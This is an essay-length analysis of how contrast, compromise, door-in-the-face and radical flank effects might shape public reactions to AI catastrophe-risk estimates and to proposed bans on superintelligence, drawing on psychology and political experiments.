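Rival theories also disagree about what people do with incomplete information. According to *Contextual effects in salary satisfaction*, Wort and colleagues proposed in 2022 that people who see a set of salaries infer a bell curve from the average and the extremes, then judge each salary by its place on the curve. Someone who did this with the 2023 survey of AI researchers, whose mean was 16.2 percent, would place 10 percent below the middle of expert opinion, even though it was well above the median of 5 percent.

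### How easily contrast disappears

An experiment on everyday health risks suggests that contrast is less dependable than the formula makes it look. In *Contrast Effects in Judgments of Health Hazards* (2003), Noel Brewer and Gretchen Chapman collected complete responses from 291 students. Each student rated some extreme hazards and then eight middling ones, such as catching the flu or spraining an ankle, as percentages from 0 to 100. Students in a pilot study had rated the middling hazards near 50 percent.

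Brewer and Chapman asked students to rate hazards by how likely each was to happen to them in the next year or by how much control they had over it. The researchers varied whether the extreme hazards were all high or all low (for likelihood, sneezing twice in one day was high and getting frostbite was low), whether there were two or eight of them, and whether students rated them on the same dimension as the middling hazards. Contrast would mean that a middling hazard got a lower rating after high extremes than after low ones.

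Brewer and Chapman found significant contrast only when students had first rated eight extreme hazards, rather than two, on the same dimension as the middling ones. These students rated the first middling hazard 0.42 standard deviations below average if the extremes were high, and 0.27 above if they were low. Brewer and Chapman call this a small effect (r = .18), accounting for about 3 percent of the variation in answers. Even among these students, the contrast was gone by the second middling hazard. Brewer and Chapman suspect that rating one moderate hazard gave students a new comparison that replaced or diluted the extreme ones. With roughly 36 students in each of the eight groups, they could also have missed a weak effect.

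If this result carries over, a listener who heard "95 percent" last month should feel no contrast today, and a listener who hears three moderate estimates in a row should feel it only for the first. Yet one comparison figure was enough to produce contrast in Windschitl's students, probably because they read both figures in the same description of the same disease. The questions about sneezing and a sprained ankle were connected only by coming one after the other. If that explanation is right, contrast between AI estimates would be strongest where somebody presents the numbers together, as in a panel discussion or a chart of different people's estimates.

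Repetition may also make the contrast effect last. Brewer and Chapman describe a 1978 experiment in which Marsh and Parducci asked people to rate the morality of various acts, from working at a summer camp for blind children to spreading sexual rumours about an acquaintance. Everyone rated the same 27 acts, mixed with 29 others that were especially good, middling or bad, depending on the group. People who saw the bad ones gave the common acts higher ratings throughout. Brewer and Chapman think the contrast lasted because the extreme examples kept coming. Someone who reads about AI every day and keeps seeing estimates above 90 percent is in a similar position.

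### The appeal of the middle

Contrast makes 10 percent seem smaller, but people who call it "reasonable" may mean that it lies between two extremes. Simonson (1989), a marketing researcher, proposed in *Choice Based on Reasons* that people who can't decide between options choose the one they can most easily justify, and that a middle option is easy to justify. He called the resulting advantage for middle options the compromise effect. If a shop adds an expensive professional camera, someone torn between a cheap basic model and a better one at a moderate price should become more likely to choose the better one over the cheap one.

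His experiments compared choices from smaller and larger sets of brands. A brand tended to gain share when adding another made it the compromise option, and the effect was stronger among people who expected to justify their choice to others. Simonson and Tversky later called the general tendency extremeness aversion, which Lewis and colleagues used to explain anchoring. *A meta-analysis of extremeness aversion* (2016) combined 142 experimental observations and found the preference for middle options robust. In *The Impact of Research Design on the Compromise Effect*, Neumann, Sinha and Böckenholt found that the size of the effect depends heavily on how researchers set up the experiment and little on who takes part.

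Simonson found the effect strongest when people expected to defend their choice to others, as a journalist or a minister's adviser would when giving a figure for AI risk. They can easily defend "10 percent" as the position between people who see no danger and people who think catastrophe is inevitable.

Simonson's work on the attraction effect suggests a related advantage for moderate estimates. People choose an option more often when the set also includes a clearly worse version of it. A listener undecided between LeCun and Hubinger may see Yudkowsky's estimate as an incautious version of Hubinger's, which gives the listener a reason to side with Hubinger.

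But shoppers choose according to taste, while the risk from AI is a question of fact. Being in the middle doesn't make an answer more likely to be right. Simonson's middle brands also combined two qualities, each of which some buyers wanted, whereas a probability has only one dimension. The compromise effect therefore fits policies better than estimates, because a policy trades protection against cost.

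Adding more high estimates may make moderate ones less appealing. In nine studies with 9,671 people, *Seemingly More Extreme* found that consumers choose more extreme options from larger sets, because larger sets tend to contain several extreme options, which makes each one seem less extreme. Yudkowsky would look like an outlier if he were the only person above 90 percent, but with Yampolskiy and Tegmark beside him, 90 percent starts to look like a recognised position, and a listener may place the middle somewhere above 10 percent.

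### When the listener also hears estimates near zero

The compromise effect requires a low estimate as well as a high one, and in most public arguments about AI somebody does say that the risk is negligible. An estimate of 10 percent is the low extreme when compared only with 95 percent, and the high extreme when compared only with 0.01 percent. Only a listener who has all three in mind can see it as the middle. Yudkowsky's estimate therefore helps Hubinger most with an audience that already takes LeCun seriously, because that audience then sees Hubinger as the compromise instead of the alarmist.

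Near-zero estimates can only partly reverse the contrast that high estimates create. Adding estimates of 0.01, 0.1 and 1 percent to the seven in the last row of the table moves the 10 percent estimate to sixth of ten, which raises *F* to 0.56. *R* stays at 0.10 because the new estimates extend the range by only half a point, so *J* rises only from 0.21 to 0.33. Adding more low estimates could not return *J* to 0.58, because with *R* at 0.10 that would require *F* to exceed its maximum of 1. On a percentage scale, a pessimist's estimate can be 85 points above Hubinger's, but a sceptic's can be at most 10 points below it.

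That changes if listeners think in ratios. LeCun's 0.01 percent is a thousandth of Hubinger's 10 percent, while 99 percent is only about ten times Hubinger's figure. If *R* is calculated from logarithms, which turn equal ratios into equal distances, 10 percent scores 0.74 among the original four estimates. Adding the three high estimates lowers the score to 0.45, and adding the three near-zero ones as well raises it to 0.65, which reverses most of the drop. Nobody seems to have tested whether listeners compare p(doom) estimates by ratio or by difference, and it probably varies with whether they hear "0.01 percent" or "one in 10,000".

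Hearing both extremes should also limit the change in a listener's own estimate. Bahník, Houdek and colleagues (2019), in *Variations on anchoring*, had 388 people estimate quantities such as a donkey's weight, in some cases after estimating the weight of a fox, an elephant or both. People who considered only the elephant first gave higher estimates for the donkey. When a fox followed the elephant, estimates were close to those given by people who had considered neither animal. The more recent animal seemed to have somewhat more influence, but that difference was not statistically significant. In another condition, people first imagined the fox's and the elephant's weights on a numerical scale, and considering a single animal then had no detectable effect. Probabilities have a familiar scale from 0 to 100 percent, so hearing "95 percent" may distort people's sense of that scale less than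 considering an elephant distorts their sense of kilograms.

### The cost of looking calm

When contrast helps the person who says "10 percent", it may also make the danger seem less serious. The listener finds Hubinger moderate because 10 percent seems small next to 95, but a one-in-ten chance that everyone dies may then seem small too. Windschitl's students showed this second effect on its own. They were not judging a speaker, and the same illness worried them less when another group was worse affected.

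This loss of concern can affect decisions. Windschitl and colleagues also described a woman called Anna who had one of two diseases, each affecting 12 percent of women, and asked students which she was more likely to have. Most chose the disease that was rarer among men. In *If I'm better than average, then I'm ok?*, a study of 249 women at a hospital cafeteria, women who read that their hypothetical risk of breast cancer was above average were more willing to take a preventive pill than those who read that it was below average (2.79 against 2.23 on the study's scale). They were also more likely to believe that the pill worked. On this evidence, a person who thinks of 10 percent as the low estimate may be less willing to accept costly precautions and may doubt that they would help.

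Whether that matters to the speaker depends on what they want. Hubinger offers his figure as a warning, which is weakened if the figure comes across as the reassuring one. The comparison doesn't hurt an executive who wants to acknowledge the risk and go on building AI, because it makes the risk look manageable and the executive look reasonable.

Hinton's image of the car that might overturn compares 10 percent with the ordinary risks of driving instead of with higher estimates, and next to those risks it is enormous. But a speaker who makes this comparison loses the advantage of sounding mild. Jensen Huang seems to have been comparing 10 percent with something close to zero when he rejected Hinton's warnings.

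## Door-in-the-face: a large request refused before a smaller one

One defence of extreme positions on AI is that if Yudkowsky demands a worldwide ban on superintelligence and governments refuse, they will more readily agree to compulsory safety testing. Psychologists have studied this sequence, the door-in-the-face technique, since the 1970s. Their experiments mostly concern favours, such as giving up an afternoon for charity, so applying their results to AI policy is an extrapolation.

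### The original experiments

Robert Cialdini and colleagues introduced the technique in *Reciprocal concessions procedure for inducing compliance* (1975). Their assistants stopped students on the Arizona State University campus and said they worked for the county's juvenile detention centre. They asked some students to take a group of young offenders to the zoo for two hours, unpaid, and 17 percent agreed. They asked others to work as unpaid counsellors at the centre for two hours a week over at least two years. All of them refused, but 50 percent agreed when then asked to make the zoo trip.

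Cialdini's team ran two more experiments, and each of the three included an extra group to rule out a simpler explanation.

| Experiment | Agreed after refusing the large request | Agreed when asked only for the small one | Agreed in the extra group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 17% | 25%, when the assistant described both favours together and let students choose |
| 2 | 56% | 32% | 11%, when a different person made the small request |
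| 3 | 54% | 33% | 33%, when the first request was as small as the second |

The extra group in the first experiment heard about the two-year commitment but never had to refuse it separately. These students were not much more willing than those who heard only about the zoo. The third experiment ruled out the possibility that people give in simply because somebody asks them twice.

The second experiment matters most for AI. In one group, students refused one person's large request, and then someone with no apparent connection to that person made the small one. Only 11 percent agreed, compared with 32 percent of students who heard only the small request. With about 20 students in each group, that difference could be chance. The gap between 11 percent and the 56 percent who agreed when the same person made both requests is much harder to attribute to chance.

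The main result has held up. Genschow, Westfal and colleagues (2021), in *Does social psychology persist over half a century?*, put the original questions to people on the University of Cologne campus. *Do Social Psychology Findings Persist Over Time*, an account for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, reports 410 participants, compared with 72 in the first experiment of 1975. Refusing a large request raised agreement to the small one about as much as it had 45 years earlier, and a first request as small as the second again did not have this effect.

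### Concession or comparison

Cialdini explained the effect by reciprocity. Someone who drops a large request for a smaller one seems to have made a concession, and the other person feels obliged to make one in return by saying yes. The rival explanation is contrast, in which two hours at the zoo seem like very little after a request for two years of counselling.

The difference matters for the claim about AI because reciprocity requires the person who made the extreme demand to back down, and Yudkowsky is not backing down when Hubinger says something milder. If contrast is enough, one person's extreme demand could help another person's moderate one.

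In *Perceptual contrast versus reciprocal concession as mediators of induced compliance*, Miller, Seligman and colleagues (1976) tried to separate the two explanations. Student callers phoned 77 other students to recruit volunteers for a mental health agency. One group heard only a request for a single two-hour session, and 29 percent agreed. Another group refused a two-year commitment before hearing the same request, and 77 percent agreed.

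The other two groups refused one two-hour job and then heard about a second that took just as long. In one group, the caller said that filling the second job would benefit him less personally. This sacrifice made nothing easier for the student, and 40 percent agreed, not significantly more than the 29 percent. In the other group, the caller said that the second job mattered just as much to him but would be easier for the student. He gave nothing up, and 79 percent agreed. Miller and colleagues found the same pattern when they counted the students who later turned up for an appointment with the programme's director: 14 percent after one request, 65 percent after the two-year request, 25 percent after the caller's sacrifice and 58 percent after the offer of easier work.

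Miller and colleagues concluded that the lower burden on the listener produces the effect. Their figures are rough because each group had only about 20 people, and listeners might see an offer of easier work as a kindness to be returned. They also acknowledged that simple contrast can't explain the 1975 experiments. If contrast were enough, students who heard about both favours at once should have agreed more often, and it shouldn't have mattered who made the second request. They suggested that people may need to consider and refuse the large request before it becomes a standard of comparison, and that they may have no reason to compare the two requests unless the same person makes both. So even the explanation more favourable to the AI claim probably requires a single requester.

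Genschow and colleagues took their replication as support for reciprocity, but the results from the group that received two small requests do not distinguish reciprocity from contrast. Both explanations predict that the technique will fail when the two requests are equal, because there is neither a concession nor a contrast.

### Why a refusal has to be uncomfortable

Other psychologists think people agree to the second request to make up for refusing the first, perhaps because they feel guilty or worry that they looked selfish. *Requester's Acceptance and Non-Acceptance of the Refusal of the Initial Request* (Terrier, Joule and Marfaing, 2011) tested this with 168 women at the University of Provence. A charity volunteer asked them to help every weekend for at least a year and, after they refused, to help on one Saturday. The volunteer either added nothing to the large request, said that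 refusing it was understandable, or said that refusing it was hard to understand.

Among women who heard only the request for one Saturday, 29 percent agreed. The ordinary technique, in which a larger request is refused first, raised that to 52 percent. When the volunteer made it clear that a refusal would be hard to understand, 74 percent agreed, but when the volunteer called a refusal understandable, only 31 percent did. The sizes of the two requests didn't change across these three versions, so contrast alone doesn't explain why calling a refusal understandable removed the effect.

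This result suggests that the technique will work poorly on people who dismiss AI risk. A student who refuses to help the hungry still knows that hungry people exist, but a senator who thinks extinction warnings are science fiction can refuse a ban on superintelligence without guilt, and so feels no need to make up for it by agreeing to a smaller request. The technique should work better on a senator who takes the danger seriously but finds a ban too expensive or impractical.

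Discomfort can also have the opposite effect. *Popular Door in the Face Persuasion Strategy Can Sometimes Backfire, Study Shows* (UT Austin, 2013) describes experiments in which the technique worked less well on people who think in abstract terms, attending to the broad meaning of a situation more than its details. These people rated themselves as more selfish after rejecting an extreme request. Human extinction is an abstract subject for most people, but nobody seems to have tested whether considering it makes them think in this way.

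### How large the effect is on average

The first experiment, in 1975, tripled the rate of agreement, but the typical effect is far smaller. Dillard, Hunter and Burgoon (1984), in *Sequential-Request Persuasive Strategies*, combined the early studies and found a correlation of 0.15 between using the technique and getting agreement, even in the best conditions. The *50-Year review of the Door-in-the-Face message strategy* (2025) found a correlation of 0.14 across 89 comparisons.

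If half of the people asked agree, a correlation of 0.14 corresponds to agreement from about 57 percent of those who refused a large request first and 43 percent of those who did not. The review also combined 53 comparisons of whether people did what they had agreed to do, and found a correlation of 0.08, or about 54 percent against 46. For a policy, telling a pollster that testing sounds fair is closer to agreeing to a request, and a vote in a legislature would be the equivalent of carrying it out.

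The technique was better at getting verbal agreement when few people would have agreed to the small request by itself, which may be true of strict AI laws. But it also worked better on students, who make up only a small part of any electorate.

Terrier and colleagues drew on four earlier meta-analyses to list the conditions under which the effect appears. The same person must make both requests, face to face and one after the other. The requests must benefit the same people or cause, and the cause must be socially worthy. Dillard and colleagues found that the delay between the requests must be short. An advocate for AI safety could easily meet the condition about a worthy cause, since preventing human extinction benefits everybody. The other conditions are hard to meet in national politics, where people mostly hear demands through the media and months may pass between them.

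### When somebody else makes the smaller request

High and moderate estimates of AI risk mostly come from different people, so the results from studies where a different person makes each request match the claim most closely.

Snyder and Cunningham (1975), in *To Comply or Not Comply*, had one organisation make a large request and a different organisation make a moderate one. Of the people who refused the large request, 22 percent agreed to the moderate one, compared with 33 percent of people who heard only the moderate request. Reliably detecting a difference of that size takes well over 100 people in each group, more than experimenters usually recruited for such studies at the time, so the result is only weak evidence that the large request reduced agreement. It gives no sign that the large request helped, however, and it is in the same direction as the fall from 32 to 11 percent in Cialdini's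 second experiment.

*Terrier's new door-in-the-face technique* (Improbable Research, 2014) quotes a summary of a more recent experiment, published by Terrier, Marfaing and Boldi in 2013. They asked 160 people to help a charity, and varied whether one or two people made the requests and whether both requests came in the same encounter. The technique worked with two requesters, but only if both were there throughout.

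So the door-in-the-face effect might occur if, say, Yudkowsky asked a parliamentary committee for a ban and another witness at the same table then asked for compulsory testing. It is less likely if the committee hears from the other witness a month later. In the 2013 experiment both people also wanted help for the same charity. Two AI witnesses who publicly disagree about the danger may look like members of different camps, and then the listener owes the second nothing for turning down the first. (Whether the public sees moderates and radicals as one movement is the central issue in research on radical flank effects.)

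### Opening high in a negotiation

A demand for a ban might instead work like an ambitious first offer in a negotiation. *The power and peril of first offers in negotiations* (Petrowsky, Boecker and colleagues, 2025) combined 90 studies with 16,334 participants. Negotiators who opened with an ambitious offer got better deals than those who opened with a moderate one, by 1.14 standard deviations on average. That figure is probably too high. Two corrections for publication bias reduced it to 0.56 and 0.32, and the 0.56 estimate was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

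It also covers only negotiations that ended in a deal. Ambitious openings made a deal less likely (g = −0.42) and left the other side less satisfied (g = −0.40). Petrowsky and colleagues found few signs of publication bias in these results, although the result on failed negotiations comes from only seven studies, all of negotiations over a single issue such as price.

They then ran two experiments with 2,121 people. In one, participants tried to buy a pharmaceutical plant for at most $25 million, and the seller opened at $21, $26, $31 or $36 million. Higher openings drew higher counteroffers, but they also made buyers expect the talks to fail and think worse of their future relationship with the seller. The buyers' anger explained much of both effects. In the other experiment, participants negotiated over several issues in the sale of a café, and the opening offer raised counteroffers less.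 The advantage of opening high may therefore shrink in a negotiation over a law, which usually has many parts.

In these experiments, a higher price made buyers think less about the plant's good points. If anchors work by bringing supporting facts to mind, it should have had the opposite effect. An extreme demand for AI regulation might similarly leave an irritated minister thinking about the person who made it instead of the reasons for it.

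Politicians and companies also meet again, so a tactic that the other side notices can hurt later negotiations. Harvard's Program on Negotiation's *The Door in the Face Technique* describes an experiment by Ricky Wong and colleagues in which 180 students negotiated as buyers or sellers, twice with the same partner. Some buyers used the technique in the first round. Sellers who noticed it trusted those buyers less, made more demanding opening offers in the second round and got better results. They were also more likely to choose somebody else for a later joint project. Sellers who were already suspicious may have been more likely to notice the tactic, so it may not account for all of the lost trust. Still, an advocate who openly says that demands for a ban exist to make testing look mild makes the tactic easier to notice.

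### What carries over to AI

A listener can disbelieve Yudkowsky's estimate that the chance of catastrophe is over 95 percent, but the estimate is not a request, so there is nothing to refuse and no refusal to feel guilty about. A lower estimate from Hubinger is therefore a different opinion, not a concession. Hinton lowered his own estimate to 10 to 20 percent, which looks more like a retreat by one requester, but his listeners had not refused anything. If hearing "95 percent" makes "10 percent" seem more reasonable, the cause would have to be contrast or some other effect.

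A single speaker can come closer to the technique in an argument. An advocate might say, "You don't accept 95 percent, so let's suppose it's only 10. Wouldn't you still want safety testing?" The listener has rejected a claim, and the speaker has given ground before making a request. No experiment described here tested whether retreating from a factual claim creates the same obligation as reducing a request. That seems doubtful, because a listener doesn't usually owe a speaker agreement for dropping a claim the listener never believed.

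A policy demand fits much better, because someone can refuse it. But the person who refuses must also hear the smaller request and see it as smaller. A member of the public who reads about a proposed ban is rarely asked for an answer, as the student on the path was. Legislators, officials and company executives do get direct requests, but they are used to people asking for more than they expect to get, so they may discount the opening demand or take it as a tactic.

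### A ban on superintelligence and a narrower one

A recent episode in the US Congress seems to meet the condition that the same person make both requests. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, describes a ban on AI systems that match or exceed human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had rules in place. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies would face what the summary calls "the corporate death penalty".

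In November, Casar called a narrower ban a priority for the next Congress, according to *Reason*'s article *Bernie Sanders' "Superintelligence" Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (2026). The ban would cover recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. This resembles door-in-the-face because the same politician asks for a broad restriction, does not get it, and then asks for a smaller one.

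The two proposals differ from the door-in-the-face technique in several details. The original bill had not become law by then, but legislators who never had to vote on it have not refused it, and they may feel no discomfort or obligation. About two months passed between the proposals, and the next Congress will have some new members who had no chance to refuse the first. Sanders hasn't retreated either. *Newsweek* reported in *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* (December 2026) that he was again calling for a pause and a ban, so anyone who thinks of the two men as a team could reasonably conclude that they have conceded nothing.

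The narrower ban may not seem smaller to the companies it would affect, because AI developers already use their models to help build the next ones. Depending on how legislators define recursive self-improvement, a company might prefer a ban on superintelligence, which nobody sells yet, to an immediate ban on part of its research. For such a company, the order of the two requests creates no contrast in Casar's favour.

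Six days after the Sanders and Casar bill was announced, Common Dreams' *Citing 'Civilizational Extinction Risk,' Khanna to Intro Bill to Ban Recursive AI* (2026) reported that Representative Ro Khanna would introduce another narrower bill, including a temporary ban on recursive AI. If door-in-the-face worked in Congress as it did in Cialdini's second experiment, Casar's narrower ban should gain more from the original bill than Khanna's. But a difference in support wouldn't prove this, because the proposals differ in content and timing, the sponsors have different allies, and legislators knew about other pressures. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) notes that people in industry and government were already calling for a pause on the most advanced AI when the original bill appeared.

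If Congress does pass a narrower ban, nobody will be able to tell from that alone whether the larger demand helped, since there is no way to observe what Congress would have done after hearing only the smaller request. A survey experiment could get closer. It could ask some randomly chosen voters or legislative staff to support a sponsor's narrower ban directly, and ask others only after they had turned down the same sponsor's full ban. A third group could turn down one sponsor's full ban and then hear another sponsor propose the narrower one. This group would match the usual situation in AI politics, and the 1975 experiments give little reason to expect that the first refusal would help the second sponsor.

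## Radical flank effects: one group's extremity and another group's support

The door-in-the-face technique requires one person to make two requests and a listener to refuse the larger one. In a radical flank effect, different groups hold the extreme and moderate positions, and nobody has to refuse anything. A voter who hears that some people want to ban superintelligence may come to think better, or worse, of people who only want safety testing. Of the six effects, this one most closely matches the AI debate, where Yudkowsky and Hubinger speak for different organisations and most of the public never responds to either.

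The sociologist Herbert Haines coined the term "radical flank effect" for the effect a radical group has on support for a moderate one. Researchers call the effect positive if the moderate group gains support and negative if it loses support. In *Radical Flank Effects*, Haines writes that whether a group counts as radical depends on how legitimate its audience finds its objectives, rhetoric and tactics. By that definition, someone who puts the chance of AI catastrophe at 95 percent could count as radical for their rhetoric alone.

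In an early study, Haines examined donations to seven major civil rights organisations between 1952 and 1970. Waging Nonviolence (2022), a magazine about protest movements, cites this work as evidence that radicals help moderates. But historical records rarely show which change caused the other. A radical group may adopt drastic tactics because a moderate rival is already winning over the public, and the rival's success will then seem to be caused by the radicals. Experiments avoid this problem because the researchers decide who reads about the radicals.

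### Experiments on animal rights and climate groups

*Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) reports two online experiments. Participants read about and rated an activist group (the flank), whose description varied. They then read about and rated a moderate group, whose description was the same for everyone.

The animal rights experiment had 1,116 participants, with equal numbers of Republicans, Democrats and Independents. The flank wanted better conditions on factory farms and less meat-eating in some versions, and an end to eating animals and using animal products in others. Its members either held peaceful marches and teach-ins, or blocked traffic, poured animal blood over streets and delivery trucks, and in some cases advocated violence against farmers. The moderate group held peaceful demonstrations against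 the mistreatment of farm animals.

The preregistered climate experiment had 1,656 participants. Depending on the condition, the radical flank wanted either to phase out fossil fuels in cars and buildings over 15 years or to end all fossil fuel use within a year. Its members either marched peacefully or damaged oil companies' property and threw stones at employees' cars. The moderate group lobbied governments, organised petitions and demonstrated peacefully.

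The table gives the average support for the moderate group.

| What participants had read about the flank | Animal rights (1 to 7) | Climate (100-point scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate agenda, peaceful tactics | 4.90 | 68.4 |
| Moderate agenda, radical tactics | 5.32 | 73.5 |
| Radical agenda, peaceful tactics | 5.12 | 70.2 |
| Radical agenda, radical tactics | 5.17 | 72.8 |

When the flank used radical tactics, average support for the moderate group rose from 5.01 to 5.25 in the animal rights experiment and from 69.3 to 73.2 in the climate experiment. Both gains are about 0.14 standard deviations. With a gain of that size, a random person who had read about a violent flank would rate the moderates higher than someone who had read about a peaceful one about 54 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if the flank made no difference. In the animal rights experiment, radical tactics also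 cut the flank's own support from 3.94 to 2.99, a drop about four times as large as the moderates' gain.

Simpson and colleagues attribute the gain to contrast. After reading about a violent flank, participants in the climate experiment rated the moderate group's tactics as less radical (14.9 out of 100, against 19.1) and identified with the group more (59.0 against 53.8). In both experiments, a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate step, fitted a chain in which the moderates seemed less radical, so participants identified with them more and therefore supported them more. This evidence is weaker than the main result because the researchers measured the intermediate steps without varying them, so people may instead identify with a group because they already support it.

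The climate experiment also showed a trace of guilt by association. Part of the moderates' gain came from participants' belief that other people supported the moderate group. Once the researchers accounted for that belief, the remaining effect of the flank's radical tactics on support for the moderates was negative.

Simpson and colleagues warn that their design favoured a positive result, because participants read about both groups within minutes of each other. With a longer gap, people might remember only that climate activists throw stones. They also expect the effect to grow when moderates publicly distance themselves from the radicals, and to shrink or reverse when opponents persuade the public that the two are one group.

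### Tactics and agendas

The flank's agenda had no significant effect on support for the moderates in either experiment. A radical agenda made participants identify with the moderates somewhat more in the animal rights experiment, but not in the climate experiment.

This finding is a problem for the claim about AI. Yudkowsky's beliefs and demands are extreme, but he promotes them by giving interviews and writing books. The closest parallel in the table is the flank with a radical agenda and peaceful tactics. Support for the moderate group was higher with that flank than with one that was moderate in both respects, by 0.22 points out of 7 in one experiment and 1.8 out of 100 in the other. Roughly 280 and 410 people, respectively, read each version, so chance could explain both gaps. The experiments don't rule out a small benefit from a radical agenda, but they give little reason to expect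 one.

The comparison may understate the effect of a radical agenda, because participants in the climate experiment rated the radical tactics 46 points more radical than the peaceful ones, but the radical agenda only 26 points more radical than the moderate one. A demand that people found much more radical might have had a visible effect.

Simpson and colleagues suspect instead that people trust actions more than words, since a group has carried out its tactics but can word its agenda to make a good impression. By that reasoning, an estimate of 95 percent should have even less effect than an agenda, because it is neither an action nor a demand. But few people would say "95 percent" to make a good impression, so listeners may take it as a sincere sign of how extreme the speaker is.

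There are two other reasons for caution in applying the results to AI. First, both moderate groups were very mild, and participants already liked them. Hubinger's group would be people who say there is more than a 10 percent chance of AI killing everyone, and an audience that finds this alarming may not see him as part of a separate, sensible camp. Second, the flank's radical tactics did not change participants' views on the wider cause. Participants were no more willing to cut down on meat and no more supportive of climate policies. If AI works the same way, a radical flank could improve a moderate organisation's standing without winning any support for compulsory testing.

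### Studies that agree and disagree

In November 2022 the British protest group Just Stop Oil spent a week blocking the M25, the motorway around London. Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues (2024) surveyed the public before and after for *Radical Climate Protests Linked to Increases in Public Support for Moderate Organizations*. An account of the survey, *Radical tactics can increase support for more moderate groups*, reports that among 1,415 people, increased awareness of Just Stop Oil was associated with increased support for Friends of the Earth, a more moderate environmental group (p = 0.004), and with more identification with it (p = 0.007).

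The study has the advantage of a real protest and a real moderate organisation, and the effect appeared over a couple of weeks instead of minutes. But nobody assigned people at random to hear about Just Stop Oil. Following climate news that month would probably have led someone both to learn about the blockade and to warm to Friends of the Earth. The UN climate summit COP27 took place at the same time, and the account attributes a rise in support for climate policies mainly to coverage of the summit. The blockade was a radical tactic, so the survey doesn't test the effect of a radical agenda.

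*Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement* describes a much larger experiment, which found no sign that extreme protests helped a more moderate climate group. The preregistered study had 8,001 participants, representative of the French population. Those in the main conditions read about a peaceful march, the occupation of an office building, a blockade of public transport or damage to infrastructure. Compared with a control condition, the extreme protests reduced support for the activists, willingness to join the climate movement and support for policies such as a carbon tax on fossil fuel companies, and more extreme protests caused larger drops. If the researchers divided people evenly, each condition had about 1,600 participants, very probably enough to detect a gain as large as the one Simpson and colleagues found.

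Smaller studies also have mixed results. In *The Radical Flank*, Dasch, Bellm and colleagues gave participants invented newspaper articles about a campaign for sustainable catering at a British university (485 people) and a campaign against fracking in the United States (455 people). The radical flank increased support for the moderates in the catering study. In the fracking study it only reduced support for the radicals, and people who sympathised with the cause reacted more strongly than others to the activists' tactics. That last result suggests that any flank effect in AI would be weaker among the sceptics whom moderates most need to persuade than among people who already worry about AI.

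Studies also disagree on whether radicals damage the cause as a whole. Stanford Graduate School of Business describes six experiments by Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff in which extreme protests made people identify less with causes including animal rights and opposition to abortion. But Anthropocene Magazine's *the backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) reports two studies by Nylund and colleagues, with 178 Australian students and 511 people in the UK, in which disruptive climate protests harmed the protesters' image without reducing support for the wider movement. Joly, in a survey experiment on mass obstruction by climate activists, likewise found that people disliked the tactic but did not significantly change their view of the activists' goals.

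The most consistent result is that radical groups lose support. Any gain for moderate groups is small. Almost all of this evidence concerns blockades, vandalism and violence, and none of it concerns groups that are extreme only in their probability estimates.

### When a moderate makes someone else look radical

People in AI circles often take the positive effect for granted. In a LessWrong post called *Radical Flank Effect and Reasonable Moderate Effect*, Simon Lermen calls it well documented and explains it through the Overton window, the range of positions considered acceptable in public debate. In his account, backing a position outside the window makes a less extreme one look moderate and helps move it inside.

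He is mainly interested in an inverse strategy, in which someone who wants to discredit one side of a two-sided debate introduces a position between the two, making the side they oppose the radical flank.

He illustrates this with a group exploring a cave as stones begin to fall. Some want to go deeper for treasure and insist that caves never collapse, while others want to turn back at once. These are the only two options until moderates propose going on slowly with helmets and call those who want to leave "cave doomers". When a big rock falls, which might have been the moment to turn back, the moderates finally persuade the reckless explorers to put on a helmet.

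Lermen's story reverses the usual claim, implying that Hubinger's 10 percent may weaken support for Yudkowsky's 95 percent by giving worried listeners a more comfortable position to settle on. Both effects could happen together, since a single comparison can make one position look more moderate and the other more extreme. The effect also doesn't depend on anyone's intentions, so a moderate who sincerely believes in helmets changes the debate just as much as one who wants to keep the group in the cave.

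How much the inverse effect matters depends on two assumptions in the story. The first is that the radical proposal could have won. Suppose 55 members of a 100-seat legislature would vote for a ban on superintelligence over doing nothing, and then somebody proposes compulsory testing. If 30 of the 55 prefer testing to a ban, and so do the 45 who oppose the ban, testing wins by 75 votes to 25. Without the moderate proposal, the ban would have passed. But if only 40 members would ever have voted for a ban, it would have failed anyway, and if those 40 support testing, it needs just 11 of the other 60 votes to pass.

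It also matters whether the moderate measure reduces the danger. In the cave, helmets are useless against a collapse. If compulsory testing caught most dangerous AI systems, accepting testing instead of a ban could be a good outcome even if the ban had enough votes to pass. People who think AI catastrophe is 95 percent likely tend to doubt that testing is enough, so they have the most reason to fear the inverse effect.

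The evidence that a moderate group reduces support for a radical one is thinner than the evidence for the ordinary flank effect. Simpson and colleagues asked participants to rate the radical flank before introducing the moderate group, so they could not detect whether the moderates lowered those ratings. The closest support comes from consumer research, where adding a middle option draws buyers away from the extremes.

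### Moderate beliefs and moderate strategies

These arguments assume that everyone agrees on who the radicals are. In *An epistemic advantage of working as a moderate*, Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, defines the two camps by what they try to achieve, though he warns that the categories may be misleading. Radicals, such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the campaign group Pause AI, campaign for costly restrictions on AI development. Moderates, including Shlegeris himself, look for cheap safety measures that AI companies might adopt and try to get the companies to spend a little more on them.

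Shlegeris argues that moderates have better conditions for thinking clearly because they have to persuade well-informed company staff who notice weak arguments, whereas radicals mostly address politicians and a public who know little about AI and whose attention they need to catch. He doesn't claim that radicals make moderates look good. He calls many radical projects exciting, and attributes the split partly to specialisation and partly to disagreement about the risks and about which measures would help.

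Yudkowsky replied that people who want to seem moderate adopt estimates that sound reasonable in their social circle, and cited the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's earlier estimate of a 5 percent risk. In his view, sounding moderate is no reason to think an estimate is correct. He was equally scathing about Yampolskiy, whom he accused of reaching "99.9999% doom" through a logical fallacy. So Yudkowsky, whom most of the public places on the radical flank, also rejects an estimate more extreme than his own.

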